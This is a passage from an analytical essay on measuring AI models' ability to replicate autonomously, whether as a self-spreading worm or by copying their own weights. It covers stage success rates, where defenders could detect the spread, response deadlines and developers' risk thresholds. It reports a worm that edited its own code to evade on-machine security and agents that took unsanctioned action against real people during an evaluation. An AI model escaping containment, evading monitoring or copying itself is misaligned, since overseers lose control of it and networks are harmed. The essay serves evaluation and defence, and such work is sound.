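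Guan and colleagues say that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, which counts only the machines whose weakness it had identified. Out of all 33 machines, the share is 70%. This slightly understates the worm's ability, because a set-up error made one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the runs. Their figure for copies, 61.8%, is a share of all 33 machines.

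The paper also gives success rates for individual attempts: 82% for identifying the weakness, 44% for gaining control and 88% for launching a copy. The text describes the 44% as a share of all attempts, but the paper's counts for each machine add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. If the 44% covers only attempts that had already identified the weakness, the expected share of all attempts is 0.82 × 0.44, or 36%, which is much closer. A chart in the paper also defines the rate this way. The 88% is a share of the machines that the worm controlled.

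| Stage | Rate per attempt | Rate per machine after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the weakness | 82% | 95% |
| Gain control, once identified | 44% | 74% |
| Launch a copy, once in control | 88% | 88% |
| All three | about 32% | 62% |

The last row of the attempt column is the product of the three rates. It agrees with a direct count, since 20.4 copies per run over 15 runs is about 306 copies from 996 attempts, or 31%. Treating the 44% as a share of all attempts would give 39% instead.

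### What the worm's replication rate measures

The agent had an 88% success rate at launching a copy, with substantial help from the harness. Guan and colleagues found that without help, the agent kept making errors when it set up the software on a new machine. They therefore built tools that packaged the worm's code, installed its dependencies and started it, leaving the model to handle any problems. They don't report a success rate without these tools, so the model's contribution to the 88% is unknown.

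The copies in the main experiment also did not run their own models. The researchers had 30 processors for 15 simultaneous runs, so every copy sent its requests back to a shared pool outside the network. Only the harness spread, and a complete replica also needs its own model.

In a smaller experiment that tested the missing part, the researchers put real processors in the five machines meant to have suitable ones and gave the agent administrator access to them. The agent launched a copy in 30 of 32 attempts (94%), but it launched a copy and got a model running there for the copy to use in only 22 (69%). The 94% is close to the main experiment's 88%, so testing this stage alone seems to have given a reasonable estimate of its success rate in full runs, at least for copying the harness.

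In the main experiment, the worm gained control of those five machines in 56 of 108 attempts. Multiplying that rate by the 69% suggests that about 36% of attempts on such machines would end with a self-sufficient replica. The real figure could well be lower, because Guan and colleagues did not run the two parts together, and the smaller experiment began from a cleaner starting point than the worm would have created for itself.

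### How retries weaken a bottleneck

Gaining control was the worm's bottleneck, but retries made it much less restrictive. By the same formula as for pass@10, an agent with a chance *p* on each independent attempt succeeds at least once in *n* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At the worm's overall 34% rate of gaining control, the chance of at least one success is 56% after two attempts, 87% after five and 98% after ten. A stage that stops two-thirds of attempts can therefore stop very few agents if they can keep trying.

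However, the worm's attempts were not independent, and the formula greatly overestimates its success on the hardest machines. On one of them, the worm failed in 53 of 54 attempts. It averaged 3.6 attempts per run, which at a 34% success rate should have been enough in about 77% of runs, but it succeeded in only one run out of 15. The worm took control of the easiest machine on its first attempt in all 15 runs.

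An average rate hides these differences, and retries also distort the average. The worm stopped attacking a machine once it had a copy there, so hard machines account for many more attempts than easy ones. For some comparisons, Guan and colleagues therefore calculated a rate for each machine and averaged those rates. Measured this way, the worm gained control 52% to 55% of the time once it had identified the weakness, compared with 44% when every attempt counts equally.

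Attempts on the same machine can also affect one another. A failed attack sometimes left a program on the target unresponsive, which could make the next attempt fail. In other cases a later attempt was more likely to succeed, because the copies shared any passwords they found and some machines could be entered only with a password from elsewhere. The researchers left out one run in which they had accidentally packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, which spread much faster once it found them.

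*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the differences between tasks from the variation between repeated attempts at one task. More attempts at the same task reduce only the uncertainty about that task. Opus 4.5's 37 runs in the Palisade experiment all had the same target, so even 1,000 more runs against it would do little to predict how the model would perform against another.

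How much retries matter depends on what the agent needs. An agent that can use any machine can skip the hard ones, so its success depends mostly on how many easy ones it can find. An agent that needs a particular machine, such as the server holding its own weights, can't switch to an easier one. The formula doesn't apply to steps such as identity checks, where one failure can rule out another attempt.

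### Partial credit

Evaluators can also use stages to report how far an agent got on average. AISI does this for its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent begins with access to the network, and the range does not test replication.

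Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole 32-step chain. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, it did so in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

The average of 22 steps doesn't describe a typical run. Three runs completed 32 steps each, so the other seven must have averaged only about 18, not many more than Opus 4.6 usually completed. The main difference was that some of Mythos Preview's runs got past the part where the rest stopped.

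If all 32 steps were equally hard and came in a fixed order, the average number of steps completed would be enough to work out how often a model finishes. Opus 4.6's average of 16 would imply a 95% chance at each step and a finishing rate of about 22%, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 would imply a finishing rate of about 46%. In fact, Opus 4.6 finished none of its runs and Mythos Preview finished three out of ten. With so few runs, either gap could be luck, but both are in the direction one would expect if some of the late steps are unusually hard. An evaluator who treated the steps as equal would have overestimated how often Opus 4.6 finishes, and one who assumed a model must average close to 32 steps to finish would have underestimated Mythos Preview.

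AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The increase from three to six between the Mythos Preview versions could easily be chance, but the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten runs. No model had done that before, so the newer version probably was more capable. Anthropic has since released newer models, including the Claude Opus 5.5 that Cao and Liu used.

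The number of steps in a range is a poor guide to how often a model will finish it. "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Yet the newer Mythos Preview finished it half as often as the 32-step range.

An evaluation's designers decide what counts as a step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" into nine milestones and scores progress by milestone. Since 32 doesn't divide evenly by nine, the milestones can't all contain the same number of steps, so the same run can get a different share of the credit when scored by milestones than when scored by steps.

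Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes an attempt to weight steps by difficulty. Test designers rate each step from 0 to 10 by how hard it would be for a human, with each extra point meaning a roughly exponential increase in difficulty. The scenario's total is at least the score of its hardest step, and the difficulty of planning the whole operation can add as many as two points. In a ten-step example based on the methods of a Russian espionage group, moving to a second machine scores 3.4 and collecting data there afterwards scores 0.8, whereas a plain step count would give them equal credit.

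These ratings are partly subjective, and Irregular bases them on what is hard for people, which may differ from what is hard for models. They still make it easier to see whether an agent with a respectable average has passed the difficult part or only the easy steps before it.

The token budget also affects where an agent stops. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. Some of its unfinished runs may therefore have stopped for lack of tokens rather than skill, and a larger budget could move the apparent bottleneck to a later step.

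Even so, knowing where an agent stopped can help evaluators interpret its final score correctly. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial equipment. AISI found that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the result was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems.

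## Where detection could stop an attempt

Hutchins and colleagues divided intrusions into stages so that defenders could see where to block them. Replication tests use these stages without defenders, so they measure what an agent can do when nobody is trying to stop it.

The web applications that Air and colleagues built as targets had none of the usual protections, such as filters for suspicious requests, limits on how fast the agent could send requests, or monitoring for break-ins. Guan and colleagues ran no antivirus, active firewall or endpoint detection (software on each machine that watches for malicious behaviour) on the 33 machines that their worm attacked. In May 2026, AISI described its ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks" and said that its results did not show how models would do against defended systems.

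AISI's ranges also gave models no reason to be careful. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Claude Mythos Preview faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered security alerts. The results therefore don't show whether a model that takes such actions in the test would be more cautious on a monitored network or doesn't know how to be.

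Evaluators have known about this gap since at least February 2025. In a talk that month, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) called an agent's ability to evade monitoring "probably the first thing" to check. Ghanem said suitable tests are scarce because hacking exercises for human players rarely include good monitoring, and the people who could build a realistic defended network are mostly busy defending real ones.

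A defender would lower some stage rates more than others. In the Palisade experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 got the weights onto the target in 35 of 36 counted runs. As a hypothetical example, if a defender had cut off half of those transfers and the agent had not tried again, its final success rate would have fallen from 81% to about 40%. The experiment does not show how many transfers a real defender would catch.

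### Results from better-defended networks

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, reviewed its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research parts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection software on its machines. The agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

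Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Succeeding in 12 of 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 76% or higher.

So automated protection did not stop the two newer models, but a person might have. Zero Energy had no security team monitoring alerts, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore did not measure whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and Zorz notes that one Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The test did not involve replication.

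*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) comes closer to a real contest because it used AI agents as both attackers and defenders. The attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without defenders, depending on the scenario, and 0% to 55% of the time with them. In a simulated military intelligence network of about 15 machines, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 fully contained the attack in 48 minutes. On a simulated company network, the same model reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed, but it didn't keep the attacker out.

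The two sets of success rates overlap, so some defended networks were no safer than some undefended ones. The best attacker in these tests was also Opus 4.6, which never finished AISI's older 32-step range in the April 2026 results. It is still unknown whether an AI defender of that strength could contain GPT-6.2 Astra.

Real defenders also have less freedom than simulated ones. In September 2026, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defences would struggle to keep pace (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An AI defender on a test range can disconnect any machine it suspects, but doing so in a company might interrupt the processing of customers' orders.

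A few tests measure evasion directly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes 22 short challenges in attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evasion. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, so at most two evasion challenges went unsolved. Because a single success counts as solving a challenge, this result is weak evidence of reliability. Like Google DeepMind's earlier challenges on staying hidden, these are separate exercises, and an agent that passes them might still be detected during a long attack.

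### What a defender could see

A replicating agent has to do several things that leave traces. Air and colleagues list network scanning, large file transfers, unusual processor use and new processes that run a model. Scanning happens while the agent looks for a target, the large transfer when it copies the weights, and the new process when it starts the replica. The unusual processor use lasts as long as the replica is working.

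The worm left other signs during and after the break-in. Guan and colleagues saw it reuse stolen passwords across machines, add its own login keys and contact other infected machines over unusual network ports. The researchers had deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, so these signs were consistent from run to run. They warn that other AI worms might not leave the same signs.

Unexpected logins are a promising sign to watch for, because agents have repeatedly used stolen login details. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, every successful move from one machine to another relied on them. Martin reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Watching for unexpected logins wouldn't reveal every attempt, though, since some agents in the Palisade experiment bypassed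 the login.

Transferring the weights should be the most noticeable step. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied is about 119 gigabytes, and moving it in an hour requires a sustained 260 megabits per second or so. Experts who spoke to Live Science thought moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, contrasted this with an ordinary worm, which is small and easy to copy.

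The transfer would look more suspicious on some networks than on others. Air and colleagues note that large model transfers and new model servers are routine in organisations that work with AI. Those organisations also own the processors a replica needs. The same transfer would stand out on an ordinary office network, but few machines there could run the model. The experts' reassurance is therefore weakest for the networks where replication is most feasible.

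Air and colleagues also suggest that defenders might miss the signs because the agents did not copy files or set up replicas the same way each time. A detector that looks for one exact pattern would miss many attempts. Watching for general behaviour, such as a machine unexpectedly starting to run a large model, would catch more but also raise more false alarms.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built installs only its harness, without the weights, on machines that can't run the model. These made up 28 of the 33 machines in their network, and they send their requests to a machine that can run it. A defender who watched only for large transfers would miss most of the infection, although the steady stream of requests between machines is also visible on a monitored network.

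Detection on network equipment that the agent doesn't control is preferable to detection on the infected machine alone, because the agent may get around security controls on a machine it occupies. The worm sometimes edited its own code to do this, so Guan and colleagues enforced their containment from outside the machines.

A company that runs a model on its servers can also look for misuse in the requests it receives, as Anthropic did with the accounts it banned. This doesn't help against a worm that runs an open-weight model on stolen machines, because no company receives its requests.

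Evaluators have had to improve their own monitoring too. After agents in an AISI test took unsanctioned action against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute has since tightened controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations.

### How fast the response has to be

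The experiments differ greatly in speed.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| One replication, Air and colleagues | 30 to 60 minutes |
| AI defender contains an attack, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | 48 minutes |
| Chain of three copies, Air and colleagues | 2 hours 41 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra completes Zero Energy (median) | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra completes Zero Energy (median) | 42.6 hours |
| Worm reaches half its network, Guan and colleagues | About 5 days |
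| Companies detect an intrusion (median, from a 2024 report) | 10 days |

The worm needed about five days to reach half of its 33 machines, or roughly seven hours per new machine. Guan and colleagues attribute this pace to the hundreds of model queries that each target required. The agents in the Palisade experiment had an easier task because they received the address of a target with a simple flaw. A real attack may spread more slowly than the worm did, because the worm's copies shared a pool of processors from the start, while a real attacker might begin with only one suitable machine.

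Air and colleagues compare their replication time with the 10-day median from the security company Mandiant. The whole worm experiment lasted less than ten days. In ten days, a chain that adds one machine an hour could reach 240 machines if no attempt failed and the agent never ran out of targets.

The comparison is rough, however. The Mandiant report predates all the models in both experiments, so its median presumably reflects intrusions by people and conventional malware. An intruder who copies some documents may be harder to spot than an agent that moves 119 gigabytes and then keeps a processor busy. Defenders might therefore detect a replicating agent in much less than ten days, but neither experiment tested this.

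After the agent is detected, a person or an automated system still has to stop it before the next copy is running. Disconnecting an infected machine before it infects another ends the chain. If the defender acts an hour too late, there is a second machine to find, and it may already be attacking a third. The worm had no central machine to switch off. Removing a copy without fixing the flaw that let it in may achieve little, because surviving copies could attack the cleaned machine again.

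What decides whether the infection grows is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before a defender removes it:

new copies per copy = success rate × attempts per hour × hours before removal

The number of copies tends to grow if each copy makes more than one new copy on average before it is removed, and to shrink if it makes fewer. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its counted runs. If each attempt took an hour and the replica moved straight on to another target, it would make one new copy in three hours on average (1/3 × 1 × 3 = 1), so defenders would have to remove copies faster than that. With half-hour attempts, they would have only an hour and a half. These are rough figures for an agent with a ready supply of easy targets. An agent that had to search for machines would be slower, giving defenders more time.

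The best response in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* came within 48 minutes, which would meet either deadline. But that defender was already in place on a small network and faced a different kind of attack. Deadlines are also getting shorter. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was almost two-thirds shorter than GPT-6 Astra's, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

### Choosing where to defend

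The transfer of the weights is a good place for a defence against both Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, since a replica can't run without weights and moving them is hard to hide. Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights, so a defender who studied its results might have concentrated on the break-in and ignored file transfers. Opus 4.6, released less than a year later, hardly ever failed at that step, so the stage where an agent fails isn't necessarily a good guide to where to put a defence.

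Defenders need to know which stages every attempt must pass through, how visible each stage is in their monitoring, and how much time they have to stop the attempt once they notice it. Milestone counts help identify the required stages, and timings for each stage would help estimate the time left. A test without a defender can't show how visible a stage is in practice, because that depends on the other activity on the network and on who is watching.

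Scanning is the earliest sign and leaves the most time to respond, but it has many harmless explanations. A new process running a large model is much more specific, but by the time it appears, the replica is nearly working. In the Palisade experiment, the whole replication took an hour at most, so a defender who waited for the clearest sign would have had only minutes to respond.

Stages are useful to defenders mainly because they identify these places to act. The agent's score at a stage doesn't measure whether a defence there would work. If an agent succeeds in 97% of its attempts to copy the weights without opposition, a defender might still stop every transfer, or might never notice any.

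To find out where detection could stop an attempt, evaluators would have to include a defender in the test and record, for each milestone, whether the defender noticed the agent, how long that took and whether the defender responded before the agent reached the next milestone. Ghanem described part of this in 2025, saying that AISI wanted to install defensive tools realistically enough to measure whether an agent set them off. Ghanem added that defenders could learn from records of such runs what an AI attacker looks like on their network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AISI plans ranges with endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Thesis9 reports that the next version of Zero Energy will test an agent that starts outside the network separately from one that already has a foothold, which should help distinguish breaking in from spreading.

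### What limits spread without detection

Some defences slow an agent down even if nobody notices it. Segmentation, for example, divides a network so that each machine can reach only some of the others. Guan and colleagues call their network a worst case because every machine could reach every other. If the same 33 machines were split into three closed groups of 11, a copy of the agent could reach 10 other machines instead of 32 and would have to cross a boundary to go further. Guan and colleagues also recommend "zero-trust" designs, in which the network checks identity and permission for every request, so that control of one machine doesn't automatically give access to the next.

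Network boundaries work only if they are configured correctly. Zorz explains that in Zero Energy, a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines on the outside. Specialists had built and reviewed that network, so ordinary companies probably make similar mistakes.

AI can help defenders find such errors before attackers do. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to search a test version of the institute's research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

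Patching, or installing updates that fix known flaws, stopped older worms such as WannaCry. When WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, many organisations had not installed a patch that had been available for months. A patch closes only one route for an AI worm that adapts to each machine, and Guan and colleagues warn that a worm able to use newly published flaws leaves defenders less time to patch. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

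Current attacks suggest that patching and other basic precautions are still worthwhile. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Every machine in the worm's network had at least one exploitable flaw, whereas a well-maintained network would have far fewer. Fewer flaws also give defenders more time to respond. In the example with Qwen3.6-27B, cutting the success rate from a third to a sixth would extend the time available from three hours to six.

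Patching offers less protection against models that can find flaws on their own. Zero Energy had no planted flaws, and both Astra models did original security research to get through it. The range's software was missing updates from September 2026 onwards, so a fully updated network might have been harder to breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, failed every attempt on the same network. The models that copied their own weights in the Palisade experiment were open-weight and much weaker than Astra, so good basic security may still keep models like those out.

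## What stage results change in risk thresholds

Many developers commit to capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both included autonomous replication in the thresholds of their first safety policies. Neither does now, though both still have thresholds for related abilities such as sabotage and hacking. A model can look close to a threshold or far from it depending on whether evaluators score whole attempts or separate stages.

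### How replication dropped out of the thresholds

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made early signs of autonomous replication a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. A model would show such signs if its aggregate success rate on a list of tasks reached 50%. Because this rate is an average over separate tasks, much like a RepliBench score, a model could reach the threshold without completing a whole replication.

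Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not automatically have to apply them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company made the change because it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and later decided that replication "at the levels we initially considered" did not call for ASL-3.

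That is a good reason to raise the threshold, but not by itself a reason to remove it. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped replication from the thresholds, as Air and colleagues note. In the changelog, Anthropic calls that version a comprehensive rewrite and doesn't mention replication. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the newest. That version's four thresholds cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

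Since the rewrite, Anthropic also no longer specifies which safeguards future models will need or which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. A replication test would now be one piece of evidence in that argument, so the stage at which runs failed could matter more than it did when a single percentage triggered safeguards.

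The threshold for misaligned systems may still cover some replicating agents. It applies to AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A model that copied its own weights out of Anthropic's servers might fit this description, but an open-weight model spreading through badly secured computers probably wouldn't.

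Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has three "tracked categories" whose thresholds can hold up a release: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI used to assess replication within a broader category called model autonomy. Version 2 made replication a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The reason OpenAI gave was that its threat models for replication (its accounts of how replication would lead to severe harm) were not yet mature enough, not that models were bad at replicating.

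OpenAI's definition of replication is also narrow, because it covers only agents that cause severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Hacking is one of those capabilities, so an agent that breaks into a server would come under cybersecurity, though one that rents a server could still count as replicating.

The Palisade experiment fits neither category well. Its agents had to hack, but their targets were easy, whereas part of OpenAI's "High" cybersecurity threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets". Successive Claude models improved mainly at copying the weights and getting the replica to respond. These are not primarily hacking skills, so a model could improve a great deal at them without moving closer to the cybersecurity threshold.

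OpenAI may change these categories. In August 2026, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the reason was that models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the same three tracked categories.

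Google DeepMind has made a similar change. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of themselves on rented hardware. The second version, from February 2025, omitted this threshold.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, lists self-replication among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. It doesn't say how well a model must replicate before the risk becomes unacceptable, because developers set their own risk tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary for the code, has three tiers for loss of control. None mentions replication by name. The closest is an example in the top tier of a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". OpenAI describes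 most of these tiers as exploratory.

Developers have published replication results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, released in 2024, succeeded at replication tasks in 0% of 100 trials, although it completed some substeps. In one task, it received access to a cloud account and had to get an open-weight model running there. The 0% success rate doesn't show which substeps GPT-4o could do or how close it came to finishing.

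More recent documents give a lot of space to how models behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it communicates with other agents when it shouldn't. These sections concern what the model tends to do, so they can't replace a test of whether it could replicate if it tried.

### Waiting for success on the whole chain

The simplest threshold is an end-to-end success rate. The 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and others, used one for cyber offence. It rated 17 models as low-risk because none completed an attack chain.

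This kind of threshold measures the outcome that people are worried about, and a model can't trigger it by doing well on easy parts. But it doesn't count near misses, and when success is rare, the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4 produced a working replica in 2 of 36 runs in the Palisade experiment. At that rate, an evaluator who made only ten attempts would have a 56% chance of seeing no successes (0.944^10 ≈ 0.56).

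The results for the three Claude models show how much the choice of threshold matters. The cut-offs in the table are invented. A "step" means getting from one milestone to the next, and the weakest step is the one with the lowest transition rate.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Opus 4, May 2025 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of runs succeed | No (6%) | No (16%) | Yes (81%) |
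| At least 10% of runs succeed | No (6%) | Yes (16%) | Yes (81%) |
| Every step succeeds at least 25% of the time | No (weakest: 23%) | No (weakest: 23%) | Yes (weakest: 85%) |
| Every step succeeds at least 20% of the time | Yes (weakest: 23%) | Yes (weakest: 23%) | Yes (weakest: 85%) |

The 50% rule would not have alerted a developer until Opus 4.6, which succeeded in most of its runs. The stage results would have shown earlier that Opus 4 could do the break-in and that Opus 4.5 was weak only at the last step. But nobody had this warning at the time, because Air and colleagues published the results for all three models together in May 2026.

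Current thresholds don't always require a whole chain. OpenAI counts a model as High in cybersecurity if it can automate either complete operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The second condition covers only part of an attack. The next level, Critical, has a similar alternative for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems.

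OpenAI has already used that alternative. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI rated Astra as its first Critical model because the model can find new flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. This reasoning makes sense for misuse, since a criminal can do the rest of the attack, but it makes less sense for autonomous replication, where the agent has to do the rest itself.

### Arguing that one stage is out of reach

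A developer can also use stage results to argue that a model is safe. If every route to replication passes through a stage that the model can't complete, the model can't replicate. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set out an inability argument of this kind for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They identify the ways a model could cause harm, choose test tasks to represent them, and use poor results on those tasks to argue that the risk is acceptable.

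The mathematics is simple. A chain can't succeed more often than any stage it has to pass through, so

P(whole chain) ≤ P(necessary stage | all earlier stages)

A developer who can show that a model almost never succeeds at one necessary stage can conclude that autonomous replication is unlikely without knowing how well the model does at the other stages. Success at some stages, however, doesn't show that the model can replicate autonomously. OpenAI says in its governance framework that some tests can help rule out a capability, but that passing them does not establish it.

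Showing that a stage is out of reach takes more failures than one might expect. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts, the upper 95% limit on its true success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. In the Palisade experiment, GPT-5 failed to start the copied model in all 20 runs that got that far, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. Evaluators could make those attempts from a saved starting point, with the same risks of bias as in the milestone method.

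A developer could not have made a strict inability argument for any of the three Claude models. Even Opus 4 completed each stage at least sometimes, and it succeeded at its weakest step in 8 of 35 runs. Its developer could have argued only that the model was unreliable, which is much less reassuring when an agent can keep trying. The inability argument would have worked better for GPT-5, but GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in a third of its runs.

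OpenAI and Anthropic both recognise that tests can underestimate a model. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, because better harnesses may bring out more ability later. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

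Anthropic's current policy therefore allows safety arguments that don't depend only on what a model can't do. When sabotage by a model first becomes plausible, the safety case can be fairly simple and rely on the model's limits. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions on the model, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines a claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities with separate claims about how likely they are to be misaligned and how well safeguards would limit the harm.

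### Estimating the expected harm

A low success rate can still be dangerous if there are many attempts or if each success does great damage. In its simplest form,

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

where the chance of success comes from the stage results. Suppose that each successful attack costs $1 million (all these numbers are invented). A model that succeeds 6% of the time over 1,000 attempts causes $60 million in expected harm. One that succeeds 81% of the time but makes only ten attempts causes about $8 million. A threshold based only on the success rate would rank these two models the wrong way round.

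SaferAI, a French non-profit, has published nine models of this kind for cyberattacks. Each breaks an attack into steps taken from ATT&CK and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Human experts and language models playing the role of experts estimate these quantities from an AI model's scores on hacking benchmarks. SaferAI then combines the estimates in a simulation that carries their uncertainty through to the result.

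This approach makes the assumptions visible, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes. It also lets developers connect stage results to the harms that their policies describe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's governance framework uses a lower bar that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

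The estimates are often weak, though. If four independent estimates are each typically wrong by a factor of three, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. An estimate of harm will also be imprecise if it multiplies precise stage results by a guess about the number of attackers.

Autonomous replication adds a further difficulty, because one success can lead to others. If each copy makes *R* new copies on average before a defender removes it, and *R* is below 1, then one initial copy leads to an average total of

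1 / (1 − *R*)

copies, including itself. This is two copies when *R* is 0.5 but ten when it is 0.9. Above 1, the number of copies tends to keep growing. Expected harm therefore doesn't rise in proportion to the success rate. The same improvement at one stage might barely matter for one agent and matter enormously for another that is already close to *R* = 1.

Nobody has measured *R* well for agents outside the laboratory, because it depends on how often they would find targets and how quickly defenders would respond. For now, a harm model of replication is more useful for finding out which of these unknowns matters most than for setting a numerical threshold.

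### What the rise from 5% to 60% measures

AISI found that success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, which is probably the best-known result on the subject. These figures are averages across RepliBench tests of separate parts of the process, so the 60% doesn't mean that the best models replicated in 60% of attempts.

An average like this can hide the one part a model can't do. In this invented example, two models have the same average across RepliBench's four domains.

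| Domain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | 60% | 40% |
| Replicating onto compute | 60% | 0% |
| Obtaining resources | 60% | 100% |
| Persistence | 60% | 100% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |
| Product | 13% | 0% |

If replication requires all four abilities, Model B can't replicate at all. Model A might succeed about 13% of the time, although multiplying scores from separate tests gives only a rough estimate. A threshold based on the average score would class the two models as equally dangerous.

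The real models were also uneven. In 2025 they were still weak at replicating onto compute and at persistence, so the rise to 60% doesn't mean that they improved equally at every stage.

The AISI average is still useful for tracking the overall trend. A rise from 5% to 60% in two years is strong evidence that models improved quickly at many of the parts. End-to-end rates in the Palisade experiment later rose too, although the two sets of numbers are not comparable because the tasks differed. A policy that used the AISI average as a trigger would repeat the design of Anthropic's 2023 threshold.

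### Early warnings and false alarms

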